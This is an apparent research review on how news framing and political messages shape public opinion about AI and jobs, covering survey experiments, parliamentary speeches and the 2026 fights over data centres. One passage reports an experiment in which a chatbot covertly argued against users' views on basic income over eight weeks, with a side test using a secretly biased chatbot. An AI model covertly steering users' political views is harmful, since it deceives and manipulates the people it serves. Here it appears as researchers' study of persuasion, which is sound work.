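Newspaper coverage of AI differs by region. Bárbara Mota used software to group 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 by subject and score their tone, drawing on six newspapers from the richer global North and six from the South (Freie Universität Berlin, 2026). She found that newspapers in countries that dominate the technology stress its risks, while those in dependent economies stress development. CARMA likewise found that outlets in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as a chance to develop, while European coverage was more cautious. Journalists in a country that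 hopes to catch up have good reason to write about catching up, so their optimism could reflect the national mood.

Lack of experience with AI might also help explain the optimism in poorer countries. AI adoption is roughly twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South, so many people in poorer countries are judging something they have hardly used. If that were the main reason, their optimism should fade as use spreads, as it has among young Americans. Growth and trust seem likelier explanations than the media, which probably reinforce an existing mood.

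### A study that could settle it

Researchers could do better by following several thousand people for a few years and recording what they read, how they use AI and what happens to them at work. A simple model of the results would be

worryᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·newsᵢₜ + c·useᵢₜ + d·workᵢₜ + gₜ + errorᵢₜ

Here worryᵢₜ is how worried person i is in month t, and aᵢ is that person's usual level of worry. Because of aᵢ, the calculation compares each person with themselves at other times, so an anxious temperament or a lifelong office career can't produce a false link. The term gₜ covers anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a recession. The letters b, c and d measure the effects of the rival explanations, which are gloomy news, using AI, and changes at work, such as a hiring freeze or an employer's new AI system.

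Researchers would have to measure news exposure with software that logs the articles people open, with their consent, as Dubèl and colleagues recommend. They should also check whether worry in March predicts news reading in April, since people who are already worried may look for bad news. Firms could help by introducing AI into similar offices six months apart, which would make the effect of experience much easier to isolate.

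If b turned out large and c and d small, Huang and Ng would have good reason to think that better stories could change minds. A large d would support people who say the terms on which employers introduce AI matter more. A serious weakness of the design is that it can't detect the effect of alarming headlines that worry the whole country equally in the same month. The model would attribute that effect to gₜ instead of the news, and the American jump in 2023 may have been such an event. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different messages.

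## What experiments show about optimistic and pessimistic messages

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. If one group answers differently, the cause is either the text or chance. A control group reads no text, and its answers show what people would have said without one.

Several teams ran experiments in 2024 that tested optimistic and pessimistic messages about AI. Reading a few paragraphs changed what people said about AI a minute later. It is less clear whether pessimistic messages work better than optimistic ones, and there is little evidence that either kind has much lasting effect.

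### One speech in three versions

The experiment closest to the argument between Huang and Amodei is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Most respondents read one of three versions of a short speech by an invented politician, and the rest read nothing.

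In the optimistic version, productivity rises, new jobs appear, and machines take over routine tasks so that people can concentrate on the creative part of their work. The politician promises to promote automation and AI and not to let "misplaced fears" stop them. In the pessimistic version, jobs disappear, pay and conditions get worse, and the benefits go to "tech tycoons". The politician promises to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician calls the effects uncertain, lists both the good and the bad ones, and promises both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue the survey, but they could go back and reread it.

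Most people were pessimistic before they read anything. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years and 24% expected it to increase them. People also knew little about the technology. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots work from a list of three, fewer than the third expected from guessing.

The main question was whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of the control group said yes. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic speech raised it by 6.7, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. Respondents also wrote arguments for or against intervention and said whether they would sign a petition. The researchers used an OpenAI language model to sort the arguments by theme. The table shows how many people out of 1,000 in each group these effects would represent, starting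 from the control group's answers.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Use pro-market arguments | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | starting point | starting point | 450 |
| Optimistic | 614 | 29 fewer | 83 more | 420 |
| Balanced | 680 | 55 more | 29 more | 415 |
| Pessimistic | 707 | 121 more | no clear change | no clear change |

These are net changes, so the pessimistic speech's gain of 67 supporters of intervention per 1,000 readers could mean that it won over 100 and put off 33. They are also estimates, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of 43 to 91 for the pessimistic speech and 2 to 50 for the optimistic one. The optimistic result depends partly on statistical adjustments for factors such as respondents' age and occupation. Without them, a difference that large would turn up by chance nearly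 one time in ten.

The figures for job losses also call for some caution. People who have just passed a quiz on a speech about job losses will naturally mention them, so part of that 121 probably reflects memory of the speech. Similarly, 83 more people per 1,000 used pro-market arguments after the optimistic speech.

Respondents could choose to support any number of nine policies. All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, education and training, and constraints on big technology companies, by similar amounts. Support for taxing firms that use robots was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced speeches also raised support for innovation tax credits, by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Amodei warns people so that governments will prepare, and on this evidence a warning makes voters want action but leaves unclear which action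 they want.

None of the speeches made people think their own job was at greater risk. Respondents seem to have been thinking about the country rather than themselves, and many of the workers Jacobs surveyed apparently did the same.

### Different results in the three countries

The effects vary a lot around the averages. The table gives each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group in the same country.

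| Country | Optimistic speech, want intervention | Pessimistic speech, want intervention | Optimistic speech, would sign a petition | Pessimistic speech, would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −5.7 | +6.3 | −5.1 | +2.4 |
| Germany | −2.4 | +2.7 | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Italy | +0.4 | +10.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 |

Only four of these twelve figures are unlikely to be due to chance: three of the American ones (−5.7, +6.3 and −5.1) and Italy's +10.8. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between the countries overall, so the table is weak grounds for general claims about how nationalities differ. It still matters for the argument about AI's image, because among Americans the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention about as much as the pessimistic speech increased it. Pessimism looks much stronger in the average across countries mainly because Italians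 barely responded to the optimistic speech and responded strongly to the pessimistic one.

The best experimental evidence for Huang and Ng's view comes from a test of a hopeful speech of about a hundred words. It made Americans, whose opinion of AI is among the worst internationally, less eager for politicians to step in and 5.2 points less willing to sign a petition for protecting workers from technology.

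### Why disagreement narrowed

In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, political speeches mostly moved people towards the view they had not held before. The researchers had expected that the speeches might make optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced speeches got more people to mention job losses, mostly among those who had been optimistic.

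This pattern could arise partly because people who already worry about job losses have little room to worry more, at least on a question that only records whether they mention such losses. It is still good news for anyone who fears that a public argument about AI would split voters into two hostile groups, since people who listened to the other side's speech moved somewhat toward its view.

The researchers also measured polarisation as 4 × O × P, where O is the share of people on the optimistic side and P the share on the pessimistic side. The index is 1 when people divide evenly into two camps and 0 when either camp is empty. Before reading anything, about 16% of the respondents with a classifiable view were optimistic and 52% pessimistic, which gives an index of 0.33.

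At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to sign a real petition on Change.org, and 320 of them (about 3%) did. Of these, 52% signed a petition for a balanced approach to technological change, 36% signed one for protecting workers and 12% signed one for promoting the technology. That gives an index of 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or 0.17, about half the earlier figure.

The fall in polarisation seems to reflect the petitions more than the speeches, because it also occurred in the control group. Signing is public, and a call for balance is easy to sign. When the researchers questioned some of the respondents again about two months later, the respondents associated the balanced petition more with happiness and political correctness than the other two, and less with anger and fear. Polarisation rose, however, among people over 65, people outside work and education, people who dislike technology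 and people in jobs highly exposed to AI. After the pessimistic speech, over-65s were 7.7 points more willing to sign the petition for protecting workers. The researchers looked at many such groups, so some of these results may be due to chance, but the result for over-65s would interest campaigners because older people vote more than the young.

### Why hopeful and balanced speeches lowered signing

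In the control group, 45% said they would sign one of the three petitions. Surprisingly, the optimistic speech lowered that share by about 3 points and the balanced speech by 3.5, while the pessimistic speech had no clear effect.

The optimistic speech mainly lowered signing of the petition for protecting workers, by 2.3 points, while the balanced speech mainly lowered signing of the petition for promoting AI, by 3.4 points. Most of the people who were put off signing had no clear opinion before the survey. Battiston and colleagues found that hardly anyone expected the petition for promoting AI to attract many signatures, including the people who had chosen it, which may be why the optimistic speech didn't increase its signatures.

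Reassurance may also be part of the explanation. Two of the fictional politicians said, in effect, that things would be fine or that they would handle both sides of the problem, and respondents who believed them would have had less reason to sign anything. This is a guess, since nobody asked respondents why they declined.

The result fits poorly with the climate comparison that Schneier and Sanders use, because the hopeful speech discouraged people from signing and the frightening one did not. Schneier and Sanders could fairly object that their kind of hope gives people something to do, whereas this politician only asked listeners to stop worrying. No experiment has yet compared a hopeful message that asks for reform with one that asks for patience.

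The researchers know how each speech changed people's stated willingness to sign the petitions, but not whether any speech changed the number who signed, because they could not match signatures to speeches. The polling company wouldn't allow the Change.org link next to the question about signing, so it appeared on the final screen, and only about one in fifteen of those who had said they would sign did so.

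### Two mock newspaper articles

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen found a much larger gap between the effects of good and bad news in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they gave Americans an invented news article of a little over 400 words. One version, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other described the harm AI might do in the same areas, such as pupils who never learn to write. The analysis covered 829 readers of the positive article, 877 of the negative one and a control group of 1,330 who saw only a one-sentence definition of AI.

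Everyone then answered on scales from 1 to 7:

| Question | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | no clear change | +0.31 |

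A change of 0.80 is equivalent to eight in ten readers each moving down one step on the seven-step scale, which is a large effect for one article in this kind of research. The negative version had two to three times the effect of the positive one on the first three questions, and only the negative version affected the last two. The negative version also lowered people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22.

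Palm and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 study by Bingaman and others, which used single-sentence messages. Support for developing AI was 58% in the control group, 59% among people who read that it could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among people who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". The negative message again had the larger effect, but the groups differed by only a few points. Palm and colleagues think longer articles have more effect because most people have not yet formed firm opinions about AI.

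Neither article was mainly about work. Each covered half a dozen subjects, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from jobs and how much from other subjects, such as surveillance. The two articles may also have differed in strength. A writer can easily make the loss of a basic skill sound worse than personalised lessons sound good, in which case a lopsided result would reflect the writing.

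### Telling workers about their own jobs

The messages from the invented politician and newspaper were about the whole economy. Other researchers have tested messages about people's own lives, and their results conflict.

Massimo Anelli of Bocconi University and three colleagues told workers in 176 occupations across three countries how well language models can do the most frequent tasks in their field, according to *What if you see it?*, a seminar announcement from FBK-IRVAPP. Battiston and colleagues report that the workers watched videos of a model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Such a video is both a message and an experience, since an accountant who watches software reconcile a set of accounts learns something she would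 not learn from a speech.

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that American workers who feared losing their job to a machine were much more likely to say they intended to join a union, retrain or switch occupation. They then told workers the probability of job loss in their occupation. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that workers preferred but not these plans, which suggests that fear and plans go together for some reason other than fear prompting the plans, such as workers already being in insecure jobs.

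Giving people a number for their own occupation seems to affect their views on taxes, but giving them a date for the arrival of powerful AI seems to affect very little. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. People given an early date became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports no meaningful change in their support for retraining or a universal basic income, and that the researchers called beliefs about automation "stubborn".

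This result is discouraging for people who hope urgency alone will make the public demand preparation. The pessimistic speech may have had a different effect because the politician said who would lose and proposed a remedy, information that a date alone doesn't provide.

Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and others, which found that candidates gained less support by promising to protect workers from automation and AI than by promising to protect them from offshoring. Later work by the same group in the United States and Canada found that people's beliefs about AI's effect on jobs correlate with their political preferences, but this doesn't show that changing the beliefs would change the preferences.

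### Whether extinction stories crowd out worry about jobs

Some critics of the AI industry say that talk of human extinction distracts the public from current harms, including lost jobs. Huang, who complains about "doomer" stories, assumes instead that they make people hostile to AI in general. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

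Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with opening lines, all on one theme: extinction, present harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes and more immediate problems. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

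Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correction for the number of hypotheses. With 69 registered in advance, a few such results would be expected by chance. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

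People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction, and job losses were among the harms that worried them most. Hearing one worrying story doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. If so, the public might stay just as worried about work even if Huang persuaded every AI executive to stop mentioning extinction.

The experiments don't settle the wider argument about distraction, though. Critics also complain that discussion of extinction takes up news space and legislators' time, which are limited even if an individual's capacity for worry is not.

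### What happens after the survey ends

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their views on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which could have made people forget a short speech. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's original effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half as large.

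Dropouts and exclusions also affected who remained in the surveys. Some of Battiston and colleagues' respondents gave up at the quiz, which the control group didn't take, and the groups given a speech ended up 16% to 20% smaller than the control group. Those who gave up tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. Reweighting the data to allow for this gave slightly stronger results, which is reassuring about the traits the researchers measured. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Both studies therefore describe people who read to the end, and most people aren't quizzed on the news they read.

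The best measure of how persuasion in a survey differs from persuasion in ordinary life comes from an experiment on a related subject, universal basic income. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to spend eight weeks using it for their everyday questions. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about money or work. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

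The single open conversation shifted people's views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for eight weeks of quiet persuasion. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the conversation made a difference of 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of persuasion made a difference of about 1 point, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Part of the reason is that four in ten of the people the message was meant for never came across it, even after the researchers added a daily economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But even people who had at least one persuasive conversation moved by only about 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The quiet version usually took up about 54 words of a conversation on another subject, compared with 212 words in the open one. Most people probably encounter stories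 about AI and jobs in the same way, as a line in a bulletin about something else.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on campaign advertisements and also found small effects, whatever the context, message, sender or audience. Velez and colleagues judge the effect of their quiet chatbot to be similar in size to that of a campaign advertisement on how favourably people view a candidate.

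If the pessimistic speech's effect shrank by the same factor of ten outside the survey, its 67 extra supporters per 1,000 would become six or seven. This is only a rough guess, because speeches and chatbots may persuade people differently. It may be too high, since real audiences also hear the other side. In the experiments on economic messages, nobody heard the two politicians argue with each other. The closest was the balanced speech, in which one person listed both possibilities, but people may react quite differently to two speakers who each say the other is wrong.

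Messages could change opinions about AI more than advertisements change votes. Voters know the candidates by election time and have usually picked a side, whereas AI was newer to people in 2024, as the chatbot question showed. People also hear stories about AI from employers, colleagues and children as well as politicians, and some of the effect may build up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly biased in its favour, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. On basic income, however, they saw no sign of the effect growing from week to week, and Dubèl and colleagues found that the tone of news about ChatGPT made no detectable difference to their Dutch readers.

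Single messages are therefore a poor explanation for the rise in American pessimism about jobs. A survey effect of several points fades within two months and is several times smaller outside the survey, so it can't produce a lasting national shift unless people hear the same story repeatedly from many sources. In that case, it is hard to tell whether the story or the events it describes caused the shift.

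### Whether negative messages are stronger

The usual claim is that bad news persuades more than good news. The experiments on AI support it only in part.

Palm and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that negative messages have larger effects than positive ones, finding effects two to three times as large. The pooled results from the three-country experiment look similar, with the pessimistic speech moving opinion by 6.7 points and the optimistic one by 2.6. But by a rough calculation from the group sizes, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the speeches were equally effective, and among Americans their effects were about equal. Only the optimistic speech affected whether people would sign something. Outside AI, negative messages don't always have the larger effect either, as Gallagher and Updegraff's review of health messages showed.

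Two things other than negativity could explain the gaps that do appear. The messages may have differed in strength, since nobody checked that the good and bad ones described equally large changes. Respondents may also have found the optimist hard to believe, especially a politician promising that the economy would expand "opportunities for everyone", because most of them already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If so, the way to improve AI's image would be to offer evidence that the hopeful claims are true, which is close to what Diamandis's followers told him.

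Pessimistic messages about AI usually seem to change people's stated views somewhat more than optimistic ones do, though the difference varies by country and question. Nobody has shown that an innate tendency to pay attention to bad news causes this difference.

### A fairer test

The speeches in the three-country experiment changed both the forecast and the promised policy, so nobody can tell which one people responded to. In a better experiment, the same speaker would say, in the same number of words, that AI will either add or remove half a million jobs over five years, and would promise the same policy either way. Researchers would also ask whether people believed the figure. If the pessimistic message still had more effect among people who found the two claims equally believable, negativity itself would be the likely cause.

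A second change would be to vary who gains, with some versions of each message saying that the savings go to shareholders and others that they go to staff as higher pay or shorter hours. So far, "tech tycoons" have appeared only alongside the warnings, so the experiments can't separate fear of losing work from resentment of the people who profit. If changing the beneficiaries moved opinion more than changing the number of jobs, that would be the first direct evidence that people react to who gains.

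Some respondents should hear both optimistic and pessimistic messages, in random order, because most people encounter both. The messages should come weekly for about two months, with the final questions six months later. Respondents who want to sign a petition should get a personal link, so that researchers can count real signatures for each message. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market*, a registered experiment that gives workers one of three descriptions of AI or none, plans to compare people by income, knowledge of AI and how likely they think they are to lose their job. Those comparisons would be worth including too.

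The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two groups, when a share p of people say yes, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each group. With p at 64%, detecting the pessimistic speech's 6.7 points takes about 820 people per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point, which is nearer to what everyday persuasion seems to achieve, takes about 37,000. Battiston and colleagues had around 2,700 people reading each speech, enough to detect about 3.7 points reliably, which is more than the 2.6 points they found for the optimistic version.

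A test in ordinary life would therefore need hundreds of thousands of people, whom researchers could reach cheaply by post but not through a survey company. They could send the matched messages as leaflets to randomly chosen voters, send nothing to other voters, and have a different organisation survey both groups weeks later without mentioning the leaflets. Many recipients would throw the leaflet away unread, and the results should include them too, because a message can't change public opinion about AI if people don't read it.

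## Whether these stories change laws

Changing people's minds about AI doesn't by itself change laws. Voters also have to care enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it, and a party has to offer the rules they want. People in many countries already want more regulation of AI, so the difficulties are in these later steps.

### Which rules people want

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical plans for regulating AI. Each plan randomly combined a goal (innovation or safety), a regulator (governments or technology companies) and a scope (national or international rules). Because the features were assigned at random, the researchers could measure how much people valued each one by how often they chose plans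 that included it.

People cared most about safety, choosing plans that aimed at it about 56% of the time and plans that aimed at innovation about 44%. Their preferences for governments over companies, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was strongest among Americans, Britons and Germans, while in China it was small enough to be due to chance. People rated even the less popular options above the middle of a seven-point scale, so most seemed to want some regulation, whatever its form.

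Support for regulation was about equal across occupations and between the political left and right. Lundgren and Tallberg think this means worry about jobs is widely shared and not confined to the workers most at risk.

Respondents in the experiment were not told what a safety rule would cost in growth, wages or cheaper services, so the result shows which goal they preferred but not how much they would give up for it. They wanted government in charge of AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between government and company rules for AI in the workplace. Demand for a law on jobs, the public's main worry, is therefore weaker than the overall figures suggest.

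Respondents with high incomes, many years of education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most legislators come from that group, so parliaments might lean towards innovation even without lobbying.

### Why few votes depend on it

In September 2026, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report for the progressive polling group Navigator Research. That was more than double the share the previous December, but far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. In November, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

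These polls may understate how much AI matters to voters, since a bookkeeper who fears that software will take her job could answer "the economy". But a politician reading the results would see no reason to put AI first.

Agreement among voters can also keep an issue out of elections. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both parties' voters agree and neither party has acted, a voter who wants regulation can't get it by switching parties.

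Opinions are also unsettled in parts of Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people surveyed in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or "don't know" when asked about AI's merits, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. The article concludes that Europeans want rules rather than bans, and that their institutions have yet to act.

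Some researchers think the right message could make the issue matter more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of several warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least. But the pessimistic speech about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested didn't clearly make people more willing to sign a petition.

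### What politicians say about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on what parties offer. It uses 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the US, Germany, India, Kenya and Brazil. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches. A Google language model then identified the 5,317 that were about work, and labelled what each speaker thought AI would do to workers and what they proposed. The model received the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. It agreed with a human coder about which speeches were relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

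Parliaments still rarely discuss AI and work, but the subject is growing quickly. It came up in about one in 520 speeches in 2023 and about one in 175 in the first four months of 2026.

The researchers sorted the proposals into four kinds of response.

| Response | Share of proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | help for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
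| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | a say for workers, limits on surveillance, temporary bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | retraining, lifelong learning, teaching people to use AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

Earlier research on automation had led political scientists to expect arguments about compensation, because people who lose out to machines ask for help. Parliamentarians hardly discussed it. Chueri and Törnberg counted 125 mentions of income support or shorter working hours in more than three years of debate. Training came up about nine times as often, and members of every party family proposed it at similar rates. Amodei says he warned about lost jobs so that governments could prepare, and several of Anthropic's proposals, such as longer unemployment benefits, are forms of compensation.

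Even the figure for restriction overstates the interest in protecting jobs. Of the restrictive proposals, 36% concerned copyright and the creative industries, the largest share, while 27% concerned safeguards against job losses, or about 6% of all proposals.

### Who tells which story

Parties discuss AI and work about equally often but differ widely in the effects they expect. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a position described AI as a threat to workers, and fewer than a third mentioned any opportunity. Among conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right, 80% to 86% of such speeches mentioned opportunities and around a third mentioned threats. Social democrats mentioned both about equally often.

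Speakers' proposals followed from their stories about AI. Those who saw a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. Greens split evenly between the two, and social democrats proposed investment more often than restriction. The radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted restriction.

Radical-right parties talk about competitiveness and falling behind, much as conservatives do, rather than warning about machines as they warn about immigrants. This is surprising because several studies have linked exposure to automation with voting for these parties. Jacobs's survey may help explain why this does them little harm, since workers who expected AI to replace them were no more likely than others to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

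Parties in government were also more optimistic than parties in opposition, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. Ministers are judged on economic growth and usually have a national AI strategy to defend.

Battiston and colleagues have a different explanation for why AI has not become a major political conflict. Their speeches changed people's opinions about policy, but two of the three made people less willing to sign anything. A politician who takes up AI might therefore persuade people without gaining any active supporters.

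That explains why politicians say so little about AI and work, but not why they are so optimistic when they do discuss it. The two studies fit together better if optimists and pessimists want different things from an audience. A minister who wants firms to adopt AI loses nothing if a reassuring speech makes people less politically active. A left-wing opposition party needs to mobilize people, and in 2024 the pessimistic speech didn't do that.

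Chueri and Törnberg point out that speeches are not laws. Coalition partners, courts, unions and employers all affect whether a speech leads to a law, and nobody has yet traced which of these 5,317 speeches did.

A warning about jobs can lead to a proposal about something else. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report claiming that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The following March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. The bill targeted something voters could see, but it had little chance of passing because the Democrats, with whom Sanders sits as an independent, were in the minority in both houses.

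### How data centres became a political issue

A data centre is an industrial building full of computers. The largest need as much electricity as a city, along with new power lines and substations. The AI newsletter Gradient Flow reports that one complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, takes a minute and 42 seconds to drive past at 70 miles an hour, and that its neighbours hear a constant hum.

Residents have three main complaints apart from the noise. They fear that utilities will charge households for the new power lines. They object to secrecy, because some officials signed nondisclosure agreements that stopped them from naming the developer or saying how much electricity it wanted. They also expect few lasting jobs, since a project may employ around 500 people during two to six years of construction and far fewer afterwards.

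Some of these complaints are weaker than they sound. Newer centres often recycle their cooling water, so they may use less than a nearby golf course. The tax revenue can also be large. Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people, or about $700 per resident.

Wisconsin residents remember Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that received substantial public support after promising 13,000 jobs and created closer to 1,000. According to Gradient Flow, the industry treats a "legitimacy problem" as a communications problem. Residents who have seen one developer break its promises have good reason to doubt the next one's, however well the company presents them.

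In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in August, partly because of concern about the environment. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of respondents to a September AP-NORC poll were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, mostly because Democrats had become more worried.

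### Maine's temporary ban

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. It would have been the first statewide freeze in the country. Nearly every Democratic legislator voted for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The state chamber of commerce asked Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, to veto it.

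Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her letter, Mills (2026) supported studying the effects of data centres without delay and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all asked for that exemption. She expected the $550 million project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones (quoted in NTD, *Maine Governor Vetoes Landmark Legislation to Temporarily Ban Data Centers*).

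Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 in favor of overriding the veto, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Melanie Sachs, the bill's Democratic sponsor, called the veto "simply wrong" and accused the governor of resisting the majority.

On the day she vetoed the ban, Maine's Governor Mills also signed a bill that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives, according to the Maine Governor's Office announcement *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The ban failed because one town wanted 100 permanent jobs, and the subsidy ended because hardly anybody wanted to pay for it. Neither decision depended on a general story about AI.

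### The ballots of November 2026

Data centres did worse when voters decided directly. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns approved outright bans. All seven Illinois measures went against development, though some were only advisory.

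Local measures reach a ballot mainly where people already care about the issue, so 40 out of 41 exaggerates how the whole country would vote. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Candidates also campaigned on data centres. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won. According to an exit poll by CBS News (2026), Brown won among voters who opposed a data centre in their community, as well as among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was doing badly. Many voters belong to more than one of these groups, so the poll can't show how many votes the issue changed.

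In Texas, the argument over data centres was mostly about tax. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wants to end their sales-tax exemption, which may cost the state about $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A community organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax break with school closures.

These votes avoided both obstacles that stop opinion about AI and jobs from becoming law. A ballot measure covers one subject, so it doesn't matter that voters rank the cost of living higher. It also doesn't need a party to propose it.

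### Whether AI itself was the target

The wording of the measures suggests that voters objected to the buildings rather than to AI use. The measures restricted megawatts and land use, and a software company in Conneaut can still use AI freely. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of building for AI among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought similar projects for years.

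Navigator's survey also suggests that people can rely on AI and still not want a data centre nearby. Americans viewed data centres overwhelmingly unfavourably, while their views of AI were mixed and most of them used it at least once a day.

But dislike of AI probably added to the opposition. The share of Americans who opposed a local data centre rose by 12 points in about five months. Very few of them can have had one built nearby in that time, so most must have been reacting to something they had heard. Gradient Flow argues that the data centre has become a proxy for whether people want AI to develop so fast and on these terms. It estimates that opposition is near 70% even among people with no project nearby, though this figure comes from commentary and not from its own survey.

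Pollsters could separate the two motives cheaply by describing the same building, with the same power demand, tax break and number of jobs, to two randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group that it would run AI and the other that it would store hospital and bank records. Equal opposition in both groups would suggest that people object to the building rather than to AI.

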